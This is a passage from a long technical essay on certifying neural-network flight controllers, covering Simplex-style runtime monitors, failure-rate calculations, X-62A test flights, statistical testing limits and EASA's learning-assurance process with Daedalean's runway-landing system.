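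Freezing the weights removes these problems. Test results stay valid, and engineers can check the network with bounds and solvers. Bosworth had to treat the F-15's weights as constant to calculate its stability margins. For changes that designers can foresee, Jacklin and colleagues recommend gain scheduling, with settings worked out in advance. They would reserve in-flight learning for cases where nobody can predict how the aircraft will behave. In civil aviation, a conventional controller and the pilot still handle those cases.

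## Monitors and back-up controllers

Engineers can also contain an untrusted network without proving anything about it, as they did on the F-15 with a floating limiter. In the general approach, called runtime assurance, a simpler, trusted monitor checks the untrusted component during operation and overrides it or replaces it with a back-up when it becomes dangerous. The assurance argument then mostly concerns the monitor and the back-up, which are ordinary software that engineers can develop to DO-178.

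### The Simplex design

The best-known version is Simplex, by Lui Sha, whose early work on the idea includes *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995). Crenshaw (2008) describes Simplex as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system keeps the safety of one and gains the features of the other.

Sorting a list is a simple example. A fast new program that nobody has verified sorts the list, and a short checker checks whether the result has the same items in the right order. If the check fails, or the new program takes too long, a slow but proven program sorts the list instead, so the final list is correct however bad the new program is.

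An aircraft is harder to protect, because by the time a bad command shows up in its motion it may be too late to correct. In the Simplex design, which Rushby describes in *Certification for Adaptive Controls*, the untrusted controller flies inside an envelope defined by a certified controller. The monitor tracks a Lyapunov function $V$, the same kind of energy-like quantity as in the F-15's stability proof, and switches to the certified controller when $V$ reaches a set limit. Suppose engineers prove that $V$ never rises while the certified controller is flying, and that the aircraft is safe as long as $V$ stays below 10. Setting the limit at 8 leaves room for $V$ to rise during the delay in switching, and it rises no further after that.

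The proof is about the certified controller, so it holds whatever the network's weights are, even if the network keeps learning in flight. Industrial shutdown systems use the same principle, but they stop the process instead of switching it to another controller.

### Acting before the edge

The monitor has to recognise danger early enough for the back-up to recover from whatever state the network has left the aircraft in. Suppose an aircraft must stay above 300 metres. It is descending at a speed $v$, the monitor and switch take a time $\tau$ to act, and the back-up then pulls up with an acceleration $a$. Before it levels off, the aircraft loses a height of

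$$v\tau + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

With a delay of half a second and a pull-up of 10 metres per second squared, the aircraft loses 150 metres when descending at 50 metres per second and 550 metres when descending at 100. To keep it above 300 metres, the monitor must act at 450 metres in the slower descent and 850 metres in the faster one. A monitor set to trip at 300 metres would detect every violation too late to prevent it. The calculation also assumes that the network doesn't steepen the dive during the half second, so a real design has to allow for the network's worst possible command. But if engineers add a huge margin, the back-up will do most of the flying and there will be little point in having the network.

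For a manoeuvring jet there is no such short formula. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, instead have the computer simulate the back-up manoeuvre from the aircraft's current state $x$. If $h$ is the margin to the nearest limit and $x_\theta$ is the predicted state after $\theta$ seconds of the manoeuvre, the computer calculates

$$h_I(x) = \min\Big\{\,h_b(x_T),\ \min_{0\le\theta\le T} h(x_\theta)\Big\}$$

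The inner minimum is the smallest margin during the manoeuvre. The other term, $h_b(x_T)$, is negative unless the manoeuvre ends, after $T$ seconds, in a condition that the back-up can maintain indefinitely. The back-up can recover from any state where $h_I$ is zero or more. Their system, Guardrails, also avoids an abrupt switch by mixing in more of the back-up's command as $h_I$ falls towards zero, until the back-up has full control.

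The US Air Force Test Pilot School flew Guardrails on a modified F-16 in September 2024, with a human pilot as the untrusted controller. The pilot tried to break limits on g-force, altitude and position. Guardrails passed all 14 test points, although the measured g-force overshot its limits by fractions of a g because the aircraft lagged behind its commands. The proof doesn't predict the size of that overshoot, because it models the aircraft as a point mass in still air with no angle of attack. The back-up, a level 180-degree turn, also assumes that the aircraft hasn't rolled past 90 degrees. *Collision Avoidance and Geofencing for Fixed-wing Aircraft with Control Barrier Functions* (2024) describes a related system that supervised a neural network, but only in a simulation of the same aircraft.

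### Multiplying the failure rates

Suppose a network gives a dangerous output once in 1,000 hours, and the monitor misses one dangerous output in 10,000. If the two fail independently, the rate of dangerous outputs that get through is

$$10^{-3} \times 10^{-4} = 10^{-7}\ \text{per hour}$$

That is good enough for a hazardous failure condition, though not for a catastrophic one. Now suppose that one in a hundred of the network's dangerous outputs comes from a blocked airspeed probe that the monitor also relies on, and that the monitor misses all of these. The rate becomes

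$$10^{-3} \times \left(0.01 + 0.99 \times 10^{-4}\right) \approx 10^{-5}\ \text{per hour}$$

which is a hundred times worse, and improving the rest of the monitor would hardly change it. To stay near $10^{-7}$, shared failures can make up no more than about one in 10,000 of the network's dangerous outputs. Collecting 10,000 dangerous outputs would take ten million hours of operation, so engineers have to argue for independence from the design, for instance by giving the monitor its own sensors, power supply and computer.

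Separate equipment is not enough, though. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues point out in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system* that we cannot assume two channels fail independently. If one has failed, the situation is probably difficult, so the other is more likely to fail too.

Rushby, in *On the reliability of Monitored Systems*, gets round this with the probability of perfection, the measure he also uses to make sense of DO-178. Whether the monitor has a flaw is settled before take-off and doesn't depend on how difficult the moment is. If $F$ is the network's failure rate, $P$ the probability that the monitor is imperfect and $M$ the failure rate from anything the two share, then

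$$\text{rate of missed failures} \le M + F \times P$$

This is cautious, because it assumes that an imperfect monitor misses everything. The $10^{-4}$ in the example now means that assessors are 99.99% confident that the monitor is perfect, which is plausible only for a very simple monitor, preferably with a formal proof. The shared term still tends to dominate. In Rushby's own example, a main safety channel and a simpler back-up channel contribute $10^{-3}$ each, which multiply to $10^{-6}$, but an allowance of $10^{-5}$ for shared errors brings the total to $1.1 \times 10^{-5}$.

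Rushby suggests that this kind of calculation may justify an arrangement that aviation guidance already allows, in which a Level C channel with a Level A monitor meets a target of $10^{-9}$. A learned controller can't simply replace the Level C channel, because it would not meet the Level C objectives. Its failure rate has to be estimated from other evidence.

A monitor with no bugs can also check for the wrong thing. Rushby cites two incidents. In 2005, tanks feeding the engines of an Airbus A340 ran dry while other tanks held plenty of fuel. A separate computer was checking for low fuel, but the warning system ignored its output unless both of the main fuel computers had failed. In 1997, an Airbus A300 was rolling so fast during a series of stalls that a monitor treated accurate readings as faulty data. It triggered a reset that blanked the displays while the pilots were trying to recover.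 False alarms like this are a risk that the monitor itself adds, and they matter more with a learned controller if the back-up is worse than that controller at flying the aircraft.

### When the aircraft is damaged

Rushby considered using Simplex to certify adaptive controllers like the F-15's. But the certified controller's envelope applies to an undamaged aircraft, and, as with the F-15's conventional controller, switching back to it after serious damage might not be safe. Either the system or the pilot would therefore have to disable this fallback after damage. Rushby calls doing so automatically "impossible to certify in my view" and thinks pilots would never use a manual switch.

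He doesn't give the reason, but it probably follows from his point that useful assumptions about damage are almost impossible to state. An aircraft could lose any part of any control surface, and it matters whether the part came off cleanly or is still flapping. Without such assumptions, engineers have nothing to check the switching rule against. For an aircraft that would otherwise crash, a poor switching rule is still better than none, but only if the rule almost never triggers on a healthy aircraft, so false alarms are a problem here too.

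Rushby is more hopeful about using Simplex to trim an aircraft more efficiently, or to reduce gain scheduling. A flight computer may have as many as 30 sets of controller settings, and each needs certifying. If an adaptive controller handled the fine control, the certified controllers would only have to be safe, so a few crude ones might be enough.

### A standard and an industry study

ASTM International has turned this design into a standard, F3269. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), was for drones. The revision, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is still mainly for drones but may also suit parts of crewed aircraft. It specifies an input manager that checks the sensor data, a monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions. Engineers must develop all of these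 to the assurance level that the safety assessment requires. The untrusted component does not have to meet that level, and the developer can upgrade it later with few changes to the approval.

The standard's most useful requirement is probably the one on coverage. If $R_1, R_2, \dots$ are the sets of conditions from which each recovery function can make the aircraft safe, and $M_1, M_2, \dots$ are the sets in which each monitor can detect misbehaviour, the system covers

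$$(R_1 \cup R_2 \cup \dots) \cap (M_1 \cup M_2 \cup \dots)$$

If the recovery functions cover 90% of the operating conditions and the monitors cover 95%, the system may cover as little as 85%. Designers must work out which conditions the system covers and ensure that nobody uses it outside them. They must also account for every delay from sensor reading to completed recovery. The standard warns against using a monitor to make up for a badly designed component.

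Redman and colleagues looked at the same designs in AFE 87, a 2020 industry project whose members included the FAA and NASA. AVSI, which ran the project, began by asking when a Simplex monitor cannot work. The project concluded that such monitors could keep a system adequately safe if they detect and intercept out-of-bounds behaviour quickly enough. It called for the monitor and back-up to meet the same standard of rigour as any safety-critical avionics, with enough redundancy to survive sensor failures.

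The project also described the "steering problem" of what to do after the monitor trips. A satellite can point its antenna in a set direction, reboot and wait for instructions. An aircraft has to keep flying, so its designers must show that the back-up is good enough in every situation they anticipate. If several monitors trip together, they must also show that the responses don't conflict.

According to Redman and colleagues, a monitor of this kind works only when conventional avionics could also do the job and the network just does it more efficiently or accurately. But much of the industry's interest is in functions that conventional software can't perform. For these, their report suggests monitors that compare the network's internal data with a reference model, but it gives no general way to identify which internal data to watch.

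### Learned controllers on the X-62A

The modified F-16 that flew Guardrails, the X-62A VISTA, has also flown learned controllers. The Test Pilot School had used the aircraft to test experimental control systems for more than two decades, so it already had a way to contain bad ones. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, its "safety trips" monitor over 200 limits. When the aircraft approaches one, they disconnect the experimental controller, stabilise the aircraft and give control to a safety pilot. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis of a Run Time Assured Neural Network Control* (Hobbs, Heiner and colleagues, 2022) explains that the trips keep experiments inside a smaller envelope than the F-16's own, so the pilot has room to recover.

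The safety trips date from the late 1990s, and the school left them unchanged when it installed AI in late 2022. Bill Gray, the school's chief test pilot, told The Air Current that every AI test was "low risk", meaning no riskier than normal F-16 flying. He also called the AI controllers "completely unproven robots", so the low rating was due entirely to the trips and the pilot.

This let the team change controllers faster than it could have if each one needed its own assurance argument. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) reports that the team could update a controller and fly it again within hours. Edwards Air Force Base, where the school is based, reports over 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software across 21 test flights. In dogfights against a crewed F-16, the aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The safety pilots never had to disconnect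 the AI in these dogfights, according to AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. That is encouraging, but 21 flights can reveal only fairly common faults. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA (2023), had already found some differences between simulation and the first AI flights, which took place in December 2022.

Limits on an aircraft's own motion also don't stop it from hitting another aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues analysed a proposed test in which a network would join formation with a crewed aircraft, and added a separate filter to prevent collisions. They also assumed daylight, clear weather and a safety pilot as the last line of defence. In an earlier formation test on the same F-16, an automatic collision-avoidance system only recorded when it would have acted, and the safety pilot provided the main protection.

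The Aviationist's *Lockheed Martin Tests Missile Evasion AI on X-62 VISTA* (2026) reports that in its 2026 tests the X-62A still carried pilots who could disconnect the AI. An uncrewed aircraft would need an automatic back-up that can recover from every situation the test pilots can.

### Why images are hard to monitor

The sorting example works because checking that a list is sorted is easier than sorting it. Engineers have no comparable check for a network that interprets images. If a short, trusted program could tell whether the airport-sign reader in the DO-178 trial was right, it could read the signs itself. In the collision-avoidance design that falls back on part of its table, engineers check the network against a table of right answers before flight, but no such table exists for camera images.

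Redman and colleagues use an image classifier as their example. A monitor can't check a requirement such as "correct 93% of the time" on a single image, and they doubt that current methods can detect the classifier's mistakes during operation. They also consider having two or three networks vote, but see no clear way to make them independent enough. Suppose two networks each miss one obstacle in 1,000. If their errors were independent, both would miss the same obstacle one time in a million. But if a tenth of each network's misses occur in fog that causes both to fail, both will miss about one obstacle in 10,000. Training them on different images might help somewhat, but fog would still obscure obstacles from both.

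The alternative is to ignore the classification and monitor its consequences. If the classifier is part of an autopilot, a monitor can use the positions that other aircraft broadcast to check that the autopilot keeps a safe distance from them. This monitor doesn't have to interpret images, but it can't detect a bird, or a vehicle on the runway that broadcasts no position. For those, it needs another detector, such as a radar, and the safety argument then depends on that detector instead of the network. That may be a good design if the radar is reliable enough. If only the camera can pick up the obstacle, the monitor has no trustworthy source to check the network against.

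### What regulators have accepted

Monitors are already common in certified aircraft systems, where they check conventional software and hardware. No civil regulator is publicly known to have approved a learned flight controller on the grounds that a monitor and back-up would contain it. When ASTM revised F3269 in 2021, there was no accepted formal guidance for certifying commercial drones with learned components. A paper on the revision by Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues had an FAA employee as a co-author, but an employee's help in writing a standard doesn't commit the FAA to accepting it.

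*Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (2025) still reports technical and procedural barriers to using machine learning in safety-critical aircraft systems. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026) concludes that certification processes still need significant advances. It is the final report of a project that studied runtime assurance, among other methods, from 2021 to 2024.

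The X-62A flights were military research, but the US Air Force also uses runtime assurance in regular service. A system on its F-16s takes control when a crash into the ground is imminent, rolls the wings level and pulls up. ASTM uses this kind of system as its first worked example, with the pilot as the untrusted component.

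## What testing and service history can show

Even with a monitor in place, the safety calculation requires the learned controller's own failure rate. The obvious way to measure it is to run the controller and count the failures. This doesn't require interpreting the network's weights, but demonstrating a very low failure rate takes an enormous amount of operation.

### Three billion hours

Zakrzewski's reasoning about random test points also works for hours of running. If a component fails at a constant rate of $\lambda$ per hour, the chance that it runs for $t$ hours without failing is $e^{-\lambda t}$. To claim with confidence $C$ that the rate is below $\lambda$, a tester must run the component until that chance has fallen to $1-C$, which gives

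$$t = \frac{-\ln(1-C)}{\lambda}$$

At 95% confidence, the top of the fraction is about 3.

| Rate per hour | Failure condition it would suit | Failure-free hours needed | One unit running non-stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-3}$ | Minor | 3,000 | 4 months |
| $10^{-5}$ | Major | 300,000 | 34 years |
| $10^{-7}$ | Hazardous | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| $10^{-9}$ | Catastrophic | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

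A single failure during the test raises the 3 to 4.7. Testing a thousand units at once would still take 342 years for the last row, and budgets rarely allow more than ten units, Butler and Finelli say in a 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*.

Software on the ground can run faster than real time. A fuel gauge that takes a reading every second takes about $10^{13}$ readings in three billion hours. The computer in Zakrzewski's 2004 patent application, at 20 million evaluations a second, could run a small network on all of them in about six days. But the tester also needs $10^{13}$ realistic tank conditions and the right answer for each, from a simulation that stays accurate even in situations that arise once in a billion hours. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) likewise argue that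 cheap computing has made very long tests of ordinary software feasible, so the main doubt is now whether the test equipment and its answers are trustworthy.

### Fixing faults along the way

Developers normally fix each fault that testing reveals, and reliability growth models extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli fitted such a model to data from six experimental programs. Removing the first six bugs from the first program cut its failure probability per input from 0.98 to 0.0008. If that trend continued, developers would have to remove 23 bugs before the program met a target failure probability of $10^{-9}$ for a ten-hour flight, and waiting for the last of them to appear would take 340,000 years. The other five programs would need between 45,000 and 680,000 years.

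Testing and fixing a program brings diminishing returns because the faults that cause frequent failures show up first. Each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the program less. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give figures for a command and control system in which nearly twelve times as much testing lengthened the average time between failures by a factor of less than four. A fix can also introduce a new fault. Retraining a network is an extreme kind of fix because it can change every weight, so hours logged by the old version are weak evidence of the new one's reliability without some further argument.

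Testing also cannot show that several versions of a program fail independently. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by Knight and Leveson, who ran 27 separately written versions of one program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independent versions would have produced. The experiment could detect this because the programs were fairly unreliable. If more reliable versions fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing will probably reveal no joint failures, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the versions are independent.

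### What prior evidence adds

Nobody starts a test knowing nothing about the product. Bayesian statistics lets an assessor combine earlier beliefs with the test results, and Littlewood and Strigini worked out how far this helps. For an assessor with no prior knowledge, the chance that a program which has run for $t_0$ hours without failure will survive another $t$ is

$$\frac{t_0}{t_0 + t}$$

After 1,000 hours without a failure, then, a program has an even chance of failing within the next 1,000. In a simple case of the general formula, prior evidence adds a number $b$ to the failure-free test time $t_0$, as if the program had already run for $b$ hours without failing. To claim an even chance that the program will run for a million hours without a failure, an assessor who can test it for only 1,000 hours must start with prior evidence equivalent to 999,000 hours. The test supplies only 0.1%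 of the total, so the argument depends almost entirely on where the prior evidence came from.

A developer's past successes are weak evidence about its next product. If a method has produced ten acceptable products out of ten, and the assessor had no earlier opinion of it, the chance that the eleventh will be acceptable is only 11/12. This figure also assumes that the eleventh resembles the others. Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing measure of similarity between software products, and ask whether an automatic landing system counts as similar to a fly-by-wire system. They conclude that combining several kinds of evidence helps, but not nearly enough to reach $10^{-9}$.

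A different sort of prior belief does better. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini say that good development practice is evidence that a program may be perfect, not evidence for any particular failure rate, and that recognising this would help with long-lived systems, among others. Rushby uses the same idea to explain DO-178. Suppose assessors are 99% sure that a program will never fail dangerously, and it then runs for $t$ hours without failing. If it is imperfect, let $y$ be its chance of surviving a period of that length. Its chance of surviving the first period and failing in the second is $y(1-y)$, which is never more than a quarter. The chance of a failure in the next $t$ hours is therefore at most about

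$$0.01 \times \tfrac{1}{4} = 0.25\%$$

whatever the failure rate of the imperfect version. Without the prior belief, it was 50%. A fleet can build on this, because each clean year supports a cautious prediction about the next year or so.

Developers can use this route for a small network backed by a proof, such as one that serves as a fuel gauge. They seem unable to use it for a network that interprets images, at least when a single error is enough to cause harm, because they already know that the network makes errors.

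### Bounds on a network's error in use

Machine-learning researchers pose the question slightly differently. They know a network's average error on the examples they have, $E_{\text{in}}$, and want its average error on everything it will meet in service, $E_{\text{out}}$. A generalisation bound states that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$E_{\text{out}} \le E_{\text{in}} + \varepsilon$$

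One family of bounds uses only the training data. The more functions a network could represent, the more easily one of them fits the training examples by luck, so $\varepsilon$ grows with the network's capacity $d$ and shrinks with the number of examples $n$. In the classical theory, leaving out constants and logarithms, $\varepsilon$ is about $\sqrt{d/n}$, and $d$ is at least roughly the number of weights. AlexNet, the image classifier that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012, had about 60 million weights and 1.2 million training images. That gives $\varepsilon \approx \sqrt{50} \approx 7$, or an upper limit of 700% on the error rate, which is uninformative because no error rate can exceed 100%.

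Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops camera-based flight software, faced this difficulty when it worked through such bounds in two projects with EASA and one with the FAA. In the FAA report, *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland*, Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues (2021) say that the classical bounds are usually uninformative for deep networks. Newer bounds rely on the fact that a trained network is often simpler than its number of weights suggests and can be compressed. They were still very loose. One guaranteed just over 5% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, where the measured accuracy was 65%. Than and Phan (2025), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks*, object that the useful bounds often need strict assumptions or extensive changes to the network. Changing the network matters less if the compressed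 version is the one installed in the aircraft.

The other family of bounds ignores the network's structure and uses fresh test data. These are much tighter, and Balduzzi and colleagues recommend relying on them for now. Their network estimates six quantities that describe where a runway appears in a camera image. They divided each error by the network's own estimate of its uncertainty, and assumed that the results follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation $\sigma$ below 5. With $n$ test images, the average error in use then differs from the measured average by at most

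$$\varepsilon = \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\sigma\,\mathrm{erf}^{-1}(1-\delta)}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $\mathrm{erf}^{-1}$ comes from tables of the normal distribution. For a million images and a $\delta$ of about one in a hundred million, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.03.

The million images were hypothetical. The team assumed that a million test images would give the same results as its smaller validation set. It also left out one runway on which the network's errors were biased, probably because the network had too little training data for it. Collecting a million real images would take 46 hours of flying at six frames a second, and 20 people would need about six weeks to label them.

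The formula also requires independent images, but successive frames of one approach are not independent. Elsewhere in the report, the team finds that the network's errors persist for roughly three seconds, or 18 frames. A million such frames would be equivalent to about 55,000 independent ones, so $\varepsilon$ would be about four times larger. That is still tolerable for an average. But an average is of limited use to a safety assessor, who worries about rare large errors, and the team's plots depart from the normal distribution mainly at the extremes.

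### When use differs from the tests

Every result so far, from the three billion hours to the runway bound, assumes that inputs in service come from the same distribution as the test inputs. EASA and Daedalean call this an essential prerequisite in their second joint report, *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024).

A small mismatch between test inputs and service inputs can outweigh a good test result. Suppose a network errs on one input in 10,000 in tests, but one input in 1,000 in service is of a kind the tests never included. The network could err on all of those, so the upper bound on its error rate in service is about 11 in 10,000. More tests of the same kind would not lower that bound.

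The runway data had such gaps. When Balduzzi and colleagues divided the possible aircraft positions into 1,000 boxes, their images covered about 700. The empty boxes were mostly dangerous situations where a landing aid would matter most, such as being very close to the runway at a large angle to it. Pilots avoid these situations, so they rarely photograph them. Developers can add simulated images or a detector that rejects unfamiliar ones, but then someone has to test the simulator or the detector. The mismatch is worse for general-purpose models because users keep finding new uses for them.

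### Lloyd's Register looks at two networks

Lloyd's Register, which has certified ships since 1760 and also assesses industrial software, took up these questions in the 1990s and commissioned a three-year project from Aston University in Birmingham. *Validation and Verification of Embedded Neural Systems* (Fischer, 1997) explains that Lloyd's Register expected clients to bring it safety-related networks soon, that its usual methods didn't cover them, and that it could be liable if a system it had certified failed.

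The Aston team proposed treating a neural network as a statistical model, like a regression, instead of as a program. *Practical Assessment of Neural Network Applications*, by Nabney, Paven and colleagues, compares the software that trains and runs the network to a compiler, which assessors can check in the usual way. The weights correspond to machine code, which nobody expects to read. Assessors then concentrate on the data, the assumptions about noise, the training runs and the performance on unseen examples. The team hoped this would suit safety cases, which are also about limiting the probability of failure.

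They tried their guidelines on two real projects, with Lloyd's Register's software assessors taking part. One was Questar, a commercial monitor that analyses brain-wave recordings to detect sleep disorders. It did in ten seconds what took a specialist an hour, and its developers had tested it on 7,200 samples. But they had set the performance targets only at the end of the project, and didn't know how other makes of recorder would affect the results. The network's error bars, its estimates of uncertainty, were unreliable on new data. The network also tended to classify unfamiliar signals as wakefulness, and the system had no check to flag them.

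The other project was an early prototype in which a network replaced the look-up tables that set a car engine's ignition timing and fuel injection. Its developers had never checked their assumption that measurement noise was normally distributed and the same everywhere.

Nabney and colleagues concluded that assessors should be able to verify a well-developed network about as effectively as conventional software. Their case studies support a narrower claim, that statistical assessment reveals real faults in how people build networks. Neither assessment produced a failure rate, and neither system was controlling anything dangerous at the time. All the statistics depend on the data being good enough and representative, but the team acknowledged that there were few if any useful tests for this.

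### What regulators rely on instead

DO-178 sets no failure rate for software because its committee found no estimation method that deserved enough confidence. Littlewood and Strigini read the standard as requiring a very low failure probability and then, because nobody can demonstrate it, accepting an insufficient substitute. They preferred the approach of Britain's nuclear regulator, whose 1991 draft guidance allowed no claim for safety-critical software better than one failure in 10,000 demands. Demonstrating that rate at 95% confidence takes 30,000 demands without a failure, which is feasible. The plant's designers have to get the rest of the risk reduction from separate equipment.

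Airliners crash very rarely, and John Downer, a sociologist at the University of Bristol, offers an explanation in *Rational Accidents* (2024). He accepts that tests and models cannot establish such low failure rates in advance, partly because no test quite matches conditions in service. Engine makers, for instance, fire dead birds into running engines, and engineers can argue indefinitely about whether the number, size and speed of the birds represent a real flock. He argues that airliners became reliable because manufacturers change their designs slowly, and because the aircraft fly so much that engineers learn from accidents and near misses what they got wrong. In an earlier article, *Trust and Technology* (2010), he argues that the FAA can't examine all the engineering in a modern aircraft itself, so it largely judges the people who do, including the manufacturers' own employees who check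 designs on its behalf.

This fits Rushby's view that experienced suppliers and familiar designs deserve some of the credit for the good record of airborne software, though it is harder to say how much. Littlewood and Strigini complain that others had used their 1993 argument to defend DO-178, reasoning that if nobody can demonstrate $10^{-9}$, it must be right to certify without a demonstration. They reply that whether one set of practices leads to fewer accidents than another is also a question about probabilities, and that the industry has collected little evidence to answer it. Downer's explanation has the same problem, because stable designs, accident investigation and DO-178's reviews were all used together, and we can't separate their effects from the safety record alone.

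Each of these supports is also doubtful for software. Littlewood and Strigini point to large systems in which, after a long series of fixes, the next fix was as likely to do harm as good, so a long history doesn't guarantee continued improvement. The Boeing 737 MAX revised a design with five decades of service, but the fatal flaw was in a function new to the 737. Trust in people also failed there. The congressional committee that investigated the crashes reported in 2020 that some Boeing employees acting for the FAA had known of safety concerns and not passed them on.

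If Downer is broadly right, a neural network has a disadvantage that better test statistics won't remove. It has no service record, its design is new, and regulators have had little chance to learn whose judgement about networks to trust. It would be sensible to start with functions whose failure does little harm, or to run the network on live data without acting on its output, as NASA did at first with the F-15's pre-trained network.

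A frozen network on 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would log three million hours a year. One year without a failure would support a failure rate of at most $10^{-6}$ per hour at 95% confidence. Supporting $10^{-7}$ would take ten years without a failure, and $10^{-9}$ would take a thousand. Those hours count only if someone would have noticed a failure, which is doubtful for a network whose output nobody used. They also count only for the set of weights that was flown. Engineers who retrain the network can replay recorded flights through both versions and compare the results, but this doesn't test situations too rare to appear in the recordings.

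## Learning assurance: the European and American rules for aviation

Regulators can't wait for a new network to build up a service record, so they have looked at how developers build and check it. EASA's approach is learning assurance, in which developers look for errors in the data and the training as well as in the code. They have to show that the trained model meets its requirements and works on inputs outside its training data. EASA and Daedalean, the Swiss company behind the runway network, worked out the idea in a joint report in 2020, which EASA called a first major step towards defining the process.

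### From a V to a W

Engineers often draw conventional development as a V. They work down the left side from requirements for the whole aircraft to requirements for each program, write the code at the bottom, and work up the right side, checking each level against its requirements. With a network, they also have to collect data, train a model and check it before writing the code that will run on the aircraft. These steps add a second V, so this is called the "W-shaped process". Balduzzi and colleagues applied this process to Daedalean's landing system in their project with the FAA.

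The system uses a single camera under the wing. One network locates runways in the image. A second network takes a 128-by-128-pixel crop around the chosen runway and estimates six numbers describing the runway's outline. Ordinary software then converts these numbers into the aircraft's position relative to the runway, smooths the results and shows the pilot how far the aircraft is from the right descent path.

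The developers begin with the operational design domain, the stated conditions in which the system has to work. Daedalean's system has to work by day, with the sun at least 5 degrees above the horizon and visibility of at least 4 kilometres. It gives guidance from 2 to 0.3 nautical miles before the runway, on descent paths of 2.5 to 8 degrees. The runway needs a hard surface and visible markings. The domain excludes touchdown and choosing between parallel runways.

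A list like this can omit features of a scene that are hard to put into words. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore suggest also measuring properties of the images, such as brightness and contrast, and applying statistical methods to large numbers of unlabelled images to find out what kinds of scene occur.

The developers then set requirements for the data. The labels must be accurate, and there must be enough images, drawn from the same range of conditions as the images in service. The hardest requirement to check is completeness, which means that the images cover that whole range. To look for gaps in its data, the Daedalean team divided only the aircraft's position into 1,000 boxes. Dividing the aircraft's orientation just as finely would give a million boxes, without counting the weather, the season or the runway itself. No team can collect images for every box, so someone has to judge which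 empty boxes matter.

The developers divide the images into three separate sets: one for training, one for comparing candidate networks (the validation set) and one for the final test. Ideally, a different team builds the test set from the written requirements, which also shows whether those requirements are clear. Before training, the developers choose the performance measures and target values, which they may not change between experiments.

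They also may not use the test images until they have picked a network, because the network that does best on a set of images usually owes part of its score to luck. Suppose a team trains 100 networks that are each wrong on 5% of images, and compares them on the same 1,000 validation images. If their errors are independent, the best one will typically be wrong on only about 3.4% of those images, but it will still be wrong on 5% of fresh ones. Real networks share many of their errors, so the bias is smaller, but it always makes the chosen network look better than it is. The developers of the airport-sign reader made a similar mistake when they looked at the test failures and then retrained.

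After choosing a network, the developers run it on the test set and look for patterns in its errors, which may reveal that the training data lacks a certain kind of image. They can also map which parts of an image influence the output, to check that the network relies on the runway and not on something beside it.

Developers then have to move the network to the aircraft. Training usually runs on graphics processors with commercial software that doesn't meet avionics standards, while the aircraft will probably use a different kind of chip. To make the network fit, developers may delete some weights or store them less precisely. For example, storing weights between −1 and 1 as 8-bit numbers turns 0.83 into 0.828. Each change is tiny, but a network may have millions of weights, so the earlier test results may no longer apply. The developers have to repeat the performance checks on the converted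 network and measure its running time and memory use on the aircraft's hardware. Finally, an independent check confirms that the test images weren't used in training and that the data matched the requirements.

A second report by EASA and Daedalean, in 2021, concentrated on this later half of the W, according to Aviation Today. The FAA project mostly tested the first half. Its landing system was still in development, and Balduzzi and colleagues cover everything after the checks on the trained model in about two pages.

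### Eighteen approaches in Florida

On 31 March 2021, a Cessna 182 carried a prototype of the system on two flights in Florida, with FAA staff on board. It made eighteen approaches, some to runways in the training data and some to runways the network had never seen. On the first approach, the system picked up the runway at 1.9 nautical miles and mostly stayed within 0.3 degrees of the path calculated from GPS. It also worked well on a runway at Vero Beach that was not in the training data, despite severe glare from the sun. But Balduzzi and colleagues also report several problems:

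- When the pilot made sharp turns, the system lost the runway for a few seconds. The prototype's computer was so slow that it could run the runway-finding network only once every 1.4 seconds.
- On two approaches to another runway at Vero Beach, a parallel runway came into view first and the system never locked on to the right one. Its own estimates of uncertainty were very high, so it gave no guidance.
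- Between airports, the system briefly tracked a river as a runway, because two bridges looked like the runway's ends.
- On one approach, it put the aircraft slightly too close to the runway and too low, because its database had the wrong runway width. A wide runway far away looks the same to a single camera as a narrow one nearby, so a width that is 5% too small makes the distance 5% too short.
- In the evening, the FAA's pilots could see a runway that the system did not detect. The final landing took place in less light than the system's limits allow.

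*Daedalean Concluded a Joint Research Project with the FAA* (AVweb, 2022) reports Daedalean's view that the system performed well, but mentions none of these problems. That view is reasonable for a prototype, particularly one that flew without its planned detector for unfamiliar images, and the system failed safely on the parallel runways. But the flights provide little evidence about its reliability. Even eighteen faultless approaches would only have shown, at 95% confidence, that the system fails on fewer than about 15% of approaches.

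The wrong width also shows that learning assurance covers only part of the system, because the error was in a conventional database and no amount of training data would have prevented it.

### EASA's levels and concept papers

EASA sorts AI systems by how they divide the work with people. At Level 0, a system processes information without affecting any decision. At Level 1, it assists a person. At Level 2, it makes some decisions or takes some actions under a person's supervision, and at Level 3 it operates with little or no human involvement. Daedalean's landing system is at Level 1 when it shows guidance to a pilot, and at Level 2 or 3 when it steers the aircraft through the autopilot.

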